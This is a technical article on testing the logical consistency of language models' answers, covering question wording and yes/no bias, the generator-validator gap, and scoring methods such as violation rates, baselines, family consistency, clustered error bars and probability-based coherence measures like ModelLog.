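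The direction of the bias varied between models. Granite 3.2 8B leaned strongly towards "no" (−0.60), Claude Opus 4.7 leaned moderately towards "no" (−0.25), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly towards "yes" (0.10). The same biases could distort a test of whether a model's stored facts are consistent, although these figures don't measure that consistency because the premises were in the prompt.

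Reversed wording can also change what an experiment seems to show. Braun compared neutral questions about legal texts, each with two named options, to yes/no versions of the same questions. In English, models chose the second option 31% to 203% more often when it was expressed as "no", and Braun concluded that they were biased towards "no". The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. But the neutral questions always listed the option equivalent to "yes" first, so a preference for the first option could produce the same shift.

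Braun's counts for "Do you agree that…?" and "Do you disagree that…?" allow a more direct check. A coherent model says yes to exactly one question in each pair, so half its answers should be "yes". Llama 3.3 70B said yes to 1,289 of the 3,394 "agree" questions and 3,125 of the "disagree" questions, which is 65% overall. The other three open-weight models said yes to 60% to 64% of the questions, and GPT-4o said yes to 49%. By this measure most of the models leaned towards "yes", although some may have had trouble with the word "disagree". GPT-4o's 49% doesn't prove it was coherent, because pairs with two yeses and pairs with two noes cancel out in the total.

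### Fixed or varied wording

Using a single fixed wording makes the answers to different statements comparable, but any quirk of that wording affects the whole test. In the experiment by Hasan and colleagues, five ways of asking a positive question gave average accuracies within about four points of each other. Accuracy on the negative versions ranged from 58% for "Is it false that…?" to 29% for "Does it not follow that…?" Changing the setting from a party to a meeting or a celebration made little difference for most models, so varying the question form is more useful than varying incidental details.

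"Not" causes particular trouble inside a question. Rewording "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" to use "not correct" and "not valid" lowered Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 78.5% to 17.5% and raised its share of "yes" answers from 23.5% to 84.5%. The questions are at least partly at fault because, as the paper points out, "Is it not correct that she left?" invites the reply "yes, it is correct". "Is it false that…?" avoids this ambiguity.

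Within a run, the condition and the conclusion of a constraint should be put to the model in the same question format. If one is a true/false item and the other a yes/no question, a conflict between the answers may come from the difference in format.

### Samples, probabilities and reasoning

The tester can sample answers from any model, and these are what a user would see. Token probabilities contain more information, since they distinguish a model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.51 from one that assigns it 0.99, but not every provider releases them. The tester also has to add up the probabilities of each answer's variants, such as "yes" and "Yes", before converting them into scores.

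Sampling settings seem to matter less than wording for one-word answers. Calanzone and colleagues got almost identical scores from ordinary sampling and from always taking the most likely token, using a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained for consistency. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* likewise found no significant effect of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sampling settings may still matter for a model that gives "yes" and "no" nearly equal probability.

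Whether to switch reasoning on depends on the purpose of the test. A model that reasons before answering can write "Kant never married, so he had no wife" and apply the implication itself. Testing with reasoning on is right for predicting how a reasoning model will behave in use, whereas direct answers reveal more about what the model produces without working through the question. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off or down wherever they could, so their low scores don't show how the same models do with it on. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning mainly helped with nested negation and conditional fallacies but added errors with quantifiers.

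### Turning text into a verdict

The simplest method is to read the first word of the reply, but this fails when a model starts with an explanation. A tight length limit makes the problem worse. Calanzone and colleagues allowed their Llama models only four tokens, which is too few for "Based on what is known about whales, no". Another option is to restrict the output to "yes" or "no", as Hasan and colleagues did for Qwen3 4B, which had failed to follow the required format in up to 96% of its replies.

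The tester also needs a rule for replies that contain no verdict. In one experiment, Calanzone and colleagues counted invalid replies as "false". This is simple, but it treats a failure to follow the format as a rejection of the statement. An invalid reply to a constraint's condition then removes the constraint from the violation rate, and an invalid reply to its conclusion adds a violation. It is better to record invalid replies as a separate category and show how the result changes under different rules.

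Longer replies need a person or a second model to judge them. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, instructed to assess one property at a time, such as whether a model had given the same answer to a question and its negated version. The judge had to compare meanings, so a synonym counted as the same answer. On this property, it agreed with human judgement in 98% of about 100 cases, while human judges agreed with each other in about 95% of 240. This level of agreement is good enough for most purposes, but a tester with different questions should repeat the check on a hand-labelled sample.

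### Generating and validating

So far the model has only judged statements supplied by the tester. Asking it to produce the answer can give different results. If a model completes "A poodle is a kind of" with "dog", it hasn't denied that a poodle is a mammal, and it may well say yes when asked. Researchers call this kind of mismatch the generator–validator gap, where the generator is the model producing an answer and the validator is the same model judging one.

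In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) found mismatches in both directions between the yes-or-no answers and the completions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The model preferred "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but it gave "mammal" a much lower probability as a completion for "poodle" than it gave the right category for many other words. For olives, "fruit" was the most likely completion, but the model answered no when asked whether they are fruit.

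Earlier work had checked whether a model accepts the answers it generates. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted a stricter measure that also covered answers the model is unlikely to produce. For each pair of a question and a candidate answer, they computed two log-odds scores:

generator score = log [P(answer) / (1 − P(answer))]

validator score = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

P(answer) is the probability of the answer's first token after the generating prompt. The gap is small if the two scores correlate highly across all the pairs, with 100 being a perfect correlation.

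They used four tasks: naming the category of a thing, finding a synonym that fits a sentence, predicting the last word of a passage, and answering trivia questions. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.2 3B, which they used only for synonyms and trivia. Their method, RankAlign, takes two pairs with clearly different generator scores and trains the model to put the validator scores in the same order. The training loss is

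−log σ(β[log P(yes | pair the generator favours) − log P(yes | other pair)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss shrinks as "yes" becomes more likely for the favoured pair than for the other.

The correlation rose by 31.8 points on average. For hypernyms, it rose from 76.4 to 94.2 in Gemma and from 78.5 to 95.0 in Llama, nearly closing the gap. Part of any such correlation comes from both scores being higher for correct pairs than for incorrect ones, but Gemma's correlation also rose among the correct pairs alone (54.8 to 87.5) and the incorrect pairs alone (45.1 to 89.0). Training carried over to new words, with a correlation of 93.3 when the test shared no words or categories with the training data. It carried over less well to new wordings, where Gemma's correlation rose from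 53.6 to 76.6 in the hardest case.

The authors describe the cost in accuracy as mild, which is fair for hypernyms. There, the chance that Gemma's validator scored a random correct pair above a random incorrect one fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, and the generator was about as accurate as before. Elsewhere the damage was sometimes severe:

| Task and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
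| Synonyms, Gemma | generator accuracy | 77.7 | 51.1 |
| Trivia, Gemma | generator ranking of correct answers | 52.8 | 9.6 |
| Trivia, Llama | correct answers the validator accepts | 100 | 5.0 |
| Trivia, instruction-trained Llama | correct answers the validator accepts | 64.3 | 0.0 |

The instruction-trained Llama rejected every correct trivia answer, even though its correlation had risen from 19.3 to 65.4. Correlation depends on how the scores vary together, not on the threshold between "yes" and "no", so it can improve while the verdicts become useless.

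A perfect match is also undesirable because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct answers, but a good generator will usually produce the more common one. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore correct the generator's score for an answer by subtracting the log-probability of the same answer when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. This removes much of the advantage of common phrases. Training with the corrected score improved the correlation by up to 27 points over the best earlier method, without making the validator worse.

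The size of the gap also depends on the material. *UQ* (2025) found that on hard questions, models' ability to check answers grows faster than their ability to produce them. With invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap only within a certain range of exposure during training. A tester should therefore not assume that a model rejects a category name just because it fails to produce it, and should use the same kind of task to get both of the answers that a constraint links.

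### A short protocol

The numbers below are reasonable minimums for a test of stored facts, not established standards.

1. Try the prompts on about 50 statements that won't be in the final test. Check how many replies are invalid, and change the format if it is more than a few percent.

2. Before the main run, write down the model version, system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning setting, length limit and rule for invalid replies. Choosing any of these after seeing the results makes it easy to pick the most flattering version.

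3. Ask every question in a new conversation, with memory features off.

4. Use at least three wordings, each with a reversed version such as "Is it false that…?", and balance the set so that half the correct answers are "yes". Report each wording separately, along with the average.

5. Repeat a random sample of about 200 questions ten times without changing anything. If a model gives its less common answer one time in five, ten repeats will reveal this about 89% of the time. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* used identical repeats in this way, as a baseline for its paraphrase test. Conflicts between different questions mean little if the same question produces nearly as many. One-word answers keep the cost down: Braun's roughly 38,000 prompts to GPT-4o cost $12.38.

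6. Publish the exact prompts, the constraints and the raw replies, with counts of "yes", "no", "cannot be determined" and invalid replies for each wording. Give accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is correct and where "no" is correct, so that readers can see any bias for themselves.

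## Scoring yes and no answers

There are three common ways to turn recorded answers into a consistency score, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Score | What it measures | Needs correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate (τ) | how often the model accepts a statement without accepting what follows from it | no |
| Pairwise agreement | how often two wordings of a question get the same answer | no |
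| Family consistency | how often the model gets every question in a group right | yes |

### The violation rate

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, write a constraint as L(x) → R(x), where x is a group of related questions, L is the condition and R is the conclusion. They define two rates:

ρ = groups with a broken constraint / all groups

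τ = groups with a broken constraint / groups where at least one condition holds

The share of all cases in which a model breaks a rule (ρ) can be much lower than the share among cases where the rule's condition holds (τ), if the condition seldom holds. Li and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on 100,000 sets of three sentences. One rule was that if the first sentence entails the second, and the second contradicts the third, then the first contradicts the third. BERT broke this rule in 1.8% of all sets, but in 49.6% of those where the condition held. After training meant to make the model more consistent, ρ fell to 0.2% while τ fell only to 46.5%. Most of the apparent improvement came from the model's answers meeting the condition less often.

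Kassner and colleagues count constraints instead of groups, so their τ is the share of applicable constraints the model breaks. They report 1 − τ as "consistency". *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?* (2022), which tested what models know about the parts of ordinary objects, kept the group version and found violation rates of 19% to 43%. These can't be compared with rates from *BeliefBank*. If a model accepts ten conditions about a bicycle and breaks one of the ten constraints, counting constraints gives 0.10, while counting groups gives 1. The group version therefore tends to rise as a tester adds constraints, even if the model is no worse at following each one.

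In Li and colleagues' data, the inconsistency rate is 60% when counted by sentence pair but 43% when counted by verdict. BERT judged 100,000 pairs of sentences in both orders. Contradiction is mutual, so a verdict of "contradiction" in one order requires the same verdict in the other. BERT gave at least one such verdict for 26,803 pairs, and the other verdict didn't match for 16,091 of these, so τ is 60%. But the 26,803 pairs contain 37,515 verdicts of "contradiction", so counting each direction as its own constraint gives 16,091/37,515, or 43%. The paper describes the 60% as the chance that the second verdict is inconsistent once the model has predicted a contradiction, but for any given contradiction verdict that chance is 43%.

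### What unrelated answers would score

A low τ can come from a model that connects two words correctly, or from one that says yes to nearly everything. Suppose a tester describes 200 people to two models and asks, in separate conversations, whether each person is a bachelor and whether each is unmarried. These are invented results:

| Bachelor? | Unmarried? | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
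| yes | yes | 72 | 72 |
| yes | no | 8 | 8 |
| no | yes | 108 | 28 |
| no | no | 12 | 92 |

Both models call 80 people bachelors and deny that 8 of them are unmarried, so τ is 8/80 = 0.10 for each. But Model C calls 180 of the 200 people unmarried, and Model D only 100.

To interpret the 0.10, we need to know what τ would be if a model's two answers had nothing to do with each other. Let a be the share of people the model calls bachelors and b the share it calls unmarried. If the answers are unrelated, the model will call someone a bachelor and deny that they are unmarried in a share a(1 − b) of cases. The condition holds in a share a, so

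baseline τ = a(1 − b) / a = 1 − b.

The baseline is one minus the share of conclusions the model affirms. For Model C it is 1 − 180/200 = 0.10, which equals the observed rate. Model C says that 90% of the people it calls bachelors are unmarried, but it says the same of 90% of everyone else, so its score is no evidence that it connects "bachelor" with "unmarried". For Model D the baseline is 0.50 and the observed rate is 0.10, a fifth of the baseline.

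By the same calculation, BERT was unreliable but far from random. Only about 19% of its verdicts were "contradiction", so unrelated verdicts would have broken the symmetry rule about 81% of the time, compared with BERT's 43%.

Baselines also depend on the test items. If nearly everyone in the descriptions is unmarried, even a perfect model will answer "yes" to "unmarried" nearly every time, and the test will have little power to distinguish it from Model C. About half the people should therefore be married. Tests of mutual exclusivity have a similar problem. The rule from "bird" to "not a fish" requires a "no" to "fish", so the baseline is the share of things the model calls fish. If 5 of 100 animals are fish and the model correctly identifies which ones, the baseline is only 0.05.

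When a test has many rules, the tester should calculate a baseline for each rule and average the baselines, weighting each by how many times the rule's condition holds. A single baseline calculated from the overall share of "yes" answers would mix easy conclusions with hard ones.

### Turning a rule round

The contrapositive of a rule swaps its two parts and negates both. "If someone is a bachelor, he is unmarried" becomes "If someone is not unmarried, he is not a bachelor". The two are logically equivalent, and the answers about the same eight people violate both. But τ changes, because the contrapositive applies to the people the model labels as not unmarried. Model C labels 20 people this way, and Model D labels 100.

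| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| τ, original rule | 8/80 = 0.10 | 8/80 = 0.10 |
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| τ, contrapositive | 8/20 = 0.40 | 8/100 = 0.08 |
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| τ divided by baseline, either way | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The baseline for the contrapositive is the share of people the model labels as bachelors, 80/200. When we score the contrapositive instead of the original rule, Model C looks four times worse and Model D looks slightly better, even though neither model's answers have changed.

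Dividing τ by its baseline removes this arbitrariness. This ratio is the share of people who break the rule divided by a(1 − b), and neither quantity depends on which way we write the rule. Unrelated answers would give a ratio of 1, and the ratio is 0 if the model never breaks the rule. Brin, Motwani and colleagues (1997) introduced the inverse of this ratio, called "conviction", in *Dynamic itemset counting and implication rules for market basket data* to find rules in shopping data. I would report both the ratio and τ, since a user who relies on the answers cares how often they conflict, whatever the baseline.

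This assumes that the tester works out the contrapositive from the original answers. The tester could instead ask the model about the negated sentences directly, which also tests how it handles "not". Calanzone and colleagues recommend checking both directions, because a model may follow a rule and break its contrapositive. In their example, Llama 2 70B rejected "an albatross is not a living thing" and accepted "an albatross is not an organism". This doesn't quite show a broken contrapositive, which would apply only if the model had accepted the first sentence. The model instead showed a familiar failure of negation consistency in its answers about "organism".

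### Constant answers

A model that gives the same answer to everything can get a perfect score on some kinds of rule.

| Rule | Always "yes" | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| bachelor → unmarried | never broken | never applies |
| bird → not a fish | always broken | never applies |
| accepts a statement → rejects its negation | always broken | never applies |
| rejects a statement → accepts its negation | never applies | always broken |

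If a model always says no, τ for the first three rules is 0/0. Some scripts turn this into 0, which looks like perfect consistency, so the tester should make sure the script outputs "undefined" instead.

Mixing positive and exclusivity rules partly protects the score against a bias towards "yes". Suppose a model ignores the questions and says yes with probability p. Among the rules that apply, it breaks positive rules at a rate of 1 − p and exclusivity rules at a rate of p. If the test contains equal numbers of both, the average is 0.5 for any p, so the model can't improve its expected score by saying yes more often. The score is still meaningless if the model hardly ever says yes, because almost no rules then apply.

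Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, trained Macaw on statements about animals and plants, about 90% of which were false. The model learned to call almost any statement false. Its F1 on new animals and plants fell from 0.81 to 0.03, but its consistency (1 − τ) only fell from 0.83 to 0.72. Someone who saw only the consistency scores would think the training had done modest harm.

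### Pairwise agreement

Paraphrases entail each other, so a tester can check whether their answers match. With n wordings of a question, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and pairwise agreement is the share of pairs with the same answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues used this score in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) for fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...", which should get the same television network.

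The score depends on the number of wordings. If one of five wordings gets a different answer from the rest, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, which gives a score of 60%. If one of ten does, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, which gives 80%. Elazar and colleagues had between 2 and 20 wordings for each kind of fact, or between 1 and 190 pairs. They averaged the scores over kinds of fact so that those with the most wordings didn't dominate.

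Yes/no answers can agree by chance. If a model says yes to a share p of questions and its answers are independent, two of them match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.50 when p is 0.5 and 0.82 when p is 0.9, so 82% agreement is no better than chance for a model that says yes 90% of the time.

A model's answers can also agree with each other and be wrong. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact, and it had perfect agreement but only 23.1% accuracy. They therefore added a stricter score, which counts a fact only if the model gets it right in every wording. The larger standard version of BERT had 48.1% accuracy on the original wordings and 61.1% agreement, but scored only 29.5% on the stricter measure.

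Pairwise agreement is unsuitable for one-way implications. A model can correctly answer no to "Does Maria own two bicycles?" and yes to "Does Maria own a bicycle?", but a score based on matching answers would count this as a failure.

### Family consistency

Family consistency applies the same all-or-nothing standard to groups of questions that may include negations and other reformulations. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, a family is a base question and four reformulations, and it passes only if the model answers all five correctly.

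A family can therefore fail without any contradiction. Five wrong answers may be consistent with each other, and a wrong "cannot be determined" fails the family even though the model has not asserted anything. Family consistency is thus a good measure of whether users can rely on a model however they phrase a question, but it is a poor guide to how often the model contradicts itself.

Larger families are harder to pass. If a model gets each answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes a family of n questions with probability pⁿ:

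| Accuracy per answer | 2 questions | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

A benchmark of medical judgements can be used to test this formula. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a form about the reliability of a clinical trial. The model should mark ten of the questions "not applicable" unless earlier answers make them relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed this rule for 98.88% of these questions. Multiplying that rate across all ten gives a predicted 89.35% of trials with every one right, and the model achieved this for 88.99%.

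The prediction was too high for weaker models. It was 11.9% for Qwen3 32B and 2.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, while the actual figures were 8.8% and 0%. Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to correlated errors and varying numbers of valid trials. But clustering errors in the same trials would leave more trials error-free, which would raise the actual figure. The questions' unequal difficulty is a more likely explanation, since a model that always fails one of the ten questions never passes a trial. Llama followed the rule for 85% of the questions in one part of the form and 48% in another.

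We can put limits on the effect of family size without assuming that errors are independent. If each of five answers is 99% reliable, the model passes between 95% of families (if every error falls in a different family) and 99% (if the errors all fall in the same families). GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right in the reformulation benchmark but passed only 60.3% of families. It would have passed at least 94.5% if the reformulations had been as easy for it as the base questions, so most of the gap must come from the reformulations being harder.

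### Confidence intervals when constraints share questions

The number of constraints can overstate the size of a test, because many constraints can share the same fact. Calanzone and colleagues' 2024 test had 169,913 constraints built from 12,636 facts about 85 animals and plants, so an average fact appeared in about 27 constraints. One mistake can therefore break several constraints. For example, a model that wrongly accepts "A poodle is a fish" may then break the rules from "fish" to "has gills", "not a dog" and "not a mammal".

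The usual standard error for a rate, √(τ(1 − τ)/n), treats every constraint as a separate piece of evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. Applied to τ, with each animal as a cluster, the method compares each animal's violations with the number we would expect from the overall rate:

SE = √(Σ (v − τa)²) / Σ a

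Here a is the number of constraints that apply to an animal, v is the number the model breaks, and the sums run over all the animals.

Suppose 20 constraints apply to each of 50 animals, and the model breaks 100 of the 1,000, so τ is 0.10. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.009 and a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.12. But suppose the model breaks all 20 constraints for five animals and none for the other 45. Then v − τa is 20 − 2 = 18 for each of the five and −2 for each of the others. The squares add up to 1,800, so the standard error is √1,800 / 1,000 = 0.042, and the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. The usual formula would give the same interval for 50 observations.

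The difference can be large with real data too. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the usual formula. Such corrections are uncommon. Most researchers still report evaluation results without any error bars, according to the paper on *evalci* (2026), a Python library that calculates clustered errors.

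Several practical points follow for consistency tests:

- Adding animals usually narrows the interval more than adding rules about the same animals.
- The same rule may fail for many animals, for instance because the model misunderstands "vertebrate". A tester who wants to generalise to new rules should also calculate the error with each rule as a cluster, and report at least the larger of the two.
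- For family consistency, the family is the unit. The 60.3% for GPT-5.4-mini has a margin of 5.1 points because there were 350 families, even though the model answered 1,750 questions.
- *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal distribution, like those above, with fewer than a few hundred data points. They fail completely when there are no violations, since the standard error is then zero. If a model breaks none of 30 unrelated constraints, its true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

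To compare two models, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them this way halves the variance of the difference. The two models may accept different conditions, in which case τ scores them on different constraints. It therefore helps to add a second comparison, limited to the constraints whose conditions both models accept.

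### Accuracy, coverage and τ together

Coverage is the share of constraints whose condition the model accepts. Multiplying it by τ gives the share of all constraints that the model breaks. To see why τ needs both coverage and accuracy beside it, suppose that 80 of the 200 people in the earlier example really are bachelors, 28 others are unmarried and 92 are married. Models C and D identify all the bachelors correctly, and three more invented models join them:

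| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | τ | Baseline τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 98.0% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 76.5% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always "yes" | 47.0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 53.0% | 0 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Seldom "yes" | 66.8% | 0.025 | 0 | 0.75 |

When the models are ranked by τ alone, the most accurate one ties for last among the four that have a score. The model that rarely answers yes classifies only five people as bachelors. It also classifies all five as unmarried, but with so few cases, its true violation rate could be as high as 45%.

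Plain accuracy can mislead when true statements are rare. A model that always said no would be about 90% accurate on the *BeliefBank* facts, so the table should give F1 instead. It should also give the number of constraints that applied and the number of clusters, so readers can tell whether a τ of zero is based on five people or five hundred.

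## Scoring probabilities instead of verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close the model came to giving the other answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.51 to "Kant was a bachelor" and 0.49 to "Kant was unmarried". With a cut-off at 0.5, it accepts the first statement and rejects the second, which counts as a violation even though the probabilities are almost equal. If the probabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.55, the model accepts both statements and passes, although it is much less sure of the conclusion than of the statement that entails it. The second case would be worse under a score based on the probabilities.

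### Two rules of coherence

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Two rules cover most consistency tests:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A entails B

The first rule holds because exactly one of the two statements is true. The second, called monotonicity, holds because B is true in every situation where A is true, and perhaps in others. The two probabilities may be equal.

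Mutual exclusivity follows from these rules. "Bird" entails "not a fish", so P(bird) can't exceed 1 − P(fish), which means P(bird) + P(fish) can't exceed 1. The contrapositive adds no new constraint either. If the probabilities of negations obey the first rule, P(A) exceeds P(B) by exactly as much as P(not B) exceeds P(not A). The size of a violation is therefore the same whether the tester writes the rule as "A entails B" or "not B entails not A", whereas τ depends on which form is used.

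A coherent model never breaks an entailment with a single condition, whatever cut-off the tester uses, provided it is the same for both statements. Entailments with two conditions are different. If A and B together entail C, coherence requires only that

P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1.

A model that gives each of two premises a probability of 0.7 can coherently give their conclusion a probability as low as 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would then accept both premises but reject the conclusion.

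### Coherence without commitment

For a yes/no question, the usual way to get a probability is to compare the two answers and ignore all other tokens:

p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.2, p is 0.78. But p is also 0.78 if the probabilities are 0.007 and 0.002, in which case the model will almost certainly write something else, so the tester should also record the total probability of "yes" and "no".

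Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, applied this formula to 204 problems from FOLIO, a set of logic problems in ordinary English. They asked each model whether a conclusion follows from some premises and, in a separate prompt, whether the negation of the conclusion follows. If p and p′ are the two probabilities of "yes", their measures are

violation = max(0, p + p′ − 1)

commitment = p + p′

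The violation is zero whenever commitment is 1 or less, so a model can avoid contradicting itself by answering "no" to everything. To measure how often the models took a position, Mohammad and Hasan counted a problem as covered if one probability was at least 0.60 and exceeded the other by at least 0.10.

| Model | Coverage | Mean commitment | Problems with a violation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
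| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.4% | 0.115 | 6.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.9% | 0.674 | 46.1% | 40.2% |
| Phi-2 | 41.7% | 1.164 | 78.9% | 44.1% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 79.4% | 1.698 | 100% | 34.3% |

These models are tiny by current standards, with 1 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Qwen2.5 3B looks by far the most coherent, but it took a position on only about 15 of the 204 problems. It rarely did so even when there was a definite answer, taking a position on 6.3% of the problems where the conclusion follows, 8.1% of those where the negation follows, and 3.2% of those where neither does. TinyLlama leaned towards "yes" on every question and so contradicted itself on every problem. Always answering that the conclusion follows would be right 39.2% of the time, more often than either of these two models.

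The exact figures may not be reliable. Qwen2.5 3B had violations on 13 problems, none larger than 0.245, so its mean violation can't be above 0.016, but the paper reports 0.025. The models differ enough that their ranking is probably still correct.

Mohammad and Hasan treat a commitment of 1 as ideal for every problem. This is wrong for the 62 problems where neither the conclusion nor its negation follows, because the right answer to both questions is "no" and commitment should be 0. A perfect model would average 142/204, or about 0.70. Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 0.674, very close to that, while getting most of the problems wrong, so mean commitment is not very informative without accuracy.

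Questions about stored facts need a different formula. Either Kant married or he didn't, so a model that gives both statements a probability of 0.1 is just as incoherent as one that gives both 0.9. The violation formula above would not penalise the first model, but |p + p′ − 1| penalises both. A model that answers 0.5 to everything still gets a perfect score, and its commitment is also exactly 1. The difference |p − p′| identifies such a model, because it is 0 when a model favours neither statement and close to 1 when it gives clear answers.

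### ModelLog and ProbCT

ModelLog is a method for scoring how well a model's next-token probabilities satisfy a logical rule. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) developed it and a set of five consistency tests called ProbCT in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. They applied the tests to models trained to continue text but not to act as chatbots. For example, they measured how likely a model was to continue "A golden retriever is a" with "mammal", rather than asking it whether a golden retriever is a mammal.

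The first step is to calibrate the probabilities. A perfectly good continuation can have a low probability just because it has many rivals. SmolLM2 135M, a very small model, gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", since countless other words would fit. After "A computer is an", the probability is 0.000033. ModelLog multiplies the odds by a rough count of the plausible continuations:

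calibrated odds = e^H × p / (1 − p)

H is the entropy of the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the total probability, such as 95%. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. In the example, e^H is about 53 after "is not an" and 61 after "is an", which gives calibrated probabilities of about 0.23 and 0.002. Richardson and colleagues report 0.58 and 0.001, which don't follow from their formula, but both pairs show a much higher probability after "is not an".

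The second step is weighted model counting. This means listing every combination of true and false for the statements in a rule, weighting each combination by its probability, and adding up the weights of those that satisfy the rule. For the rule from "dog" to "mammal", let p be the calibrated probability of "dog" and q that of "mammal":

| Dog | Mammal | Weight | Weight if p = q = 0.6 | Satisfies the rule |
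|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | pq | 0.36 | yes |
| true | false | p(1 − q) | 0.24 | no |
| false | true | (1 − p)q | 0.24 | yes |
| false | false | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.16 | yes |

Only the second row breaks the rule, so the score is 1 − p(1 − q), or 0.76 in this example. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two statements are independent.

The last step corrects for chance. Three of the four combinations satisfy an implication, so a model that gave every statement a probability of 0.5 would score 0.75. The corrected score is

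(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which is 0 at the baseline and 1 when the model satisfies the rule completely. ProbCT's main measure is the share of examples that score above the baseline.

The examples come from WordNet and from YAGO, a database of facts about named people, places and things. A language model filtered out statements that were unnatural, ambiguous, obscure or false, and two people who checked samples each approved at least 88% of what it had kept. These are the results for the smallest and largest model in each family:

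| Model | Forward implication | Transitivity | Negation | Spatial exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 79.7% | 81.0% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 45.2% | 40.4% | 19.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7% | 52.7% | 23.1% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 82.8% | 76.4% | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.1% | 56.4% | 20.9% | 12.6% |

Forward implication is the rule that anything in a narrow category is also in the broader one, and spatial exclusivity is the rule that, for example, Paris can't be in both France and Germany. Surprisingly, larger models did worse on forward implication and transitivity. The exact scores are less certain than this trend. In a second analysis in the same paper, Gemma-3 fell from 75.4% to 38.3% on forward implication, and two other calibration methods raised Gemma-3 12B's score on spatial exclusivity from 23.8%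 to 44.4% and 59.4%. The larger models did worse on forward implication with every calibration method.

### What the ModelLog score measures

The independence assumption makes the score a poor guide to coherence. If a model's probabilities fully reflected the fact that dogs are mammals, the combination "dog but not mammal" would have zero weight, and the implication would score 1 whatever p and q were. ModelLog instead gives that combination a weight of p(1 − q), because it treats the two statements as independent.

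| p (dog) | q (mammal) | Coherent | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | yes | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | no | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | no | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | no | 0.37 | −1.52 |

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 are coherent, but they score barely above the baseline and lower than two of the incoherent pairs, because the score depends on confidence as well as coherence.

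A score below the baseline still shows that a pair violates monotonicity. If p is no greater than q, then p(1 − q) is at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, so a coherent pair can't score below 0.75. But incoherent pairs can also score above the baseline, as the third and fourth rows show, so the share of examples above it tends to overstate coherence. For Gemma-3 12B, 38.3% of examples scored above the baseline in the second analysis, but the conclusion was more probable than the condition in only 30.1%. For the 270M model, the figures were 75.4% and 64.7%. Larger models also do worse by the direct rule, so the independence assumption can't explain the trend.

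A better explanation is that a likely continuation is not the same thing as a belief. Richardson and colleagues give the example "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of", where the Latin name refers to the cat flea:

| Continuation | Gemma-3 270M | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| flea | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| insect | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The larger model gets a corrected score of −2.21 and the smaller one 0.94. But the larger model gave the more specific answer, as a biologist would, and nothing here suggests it would deny that fleas are insects.

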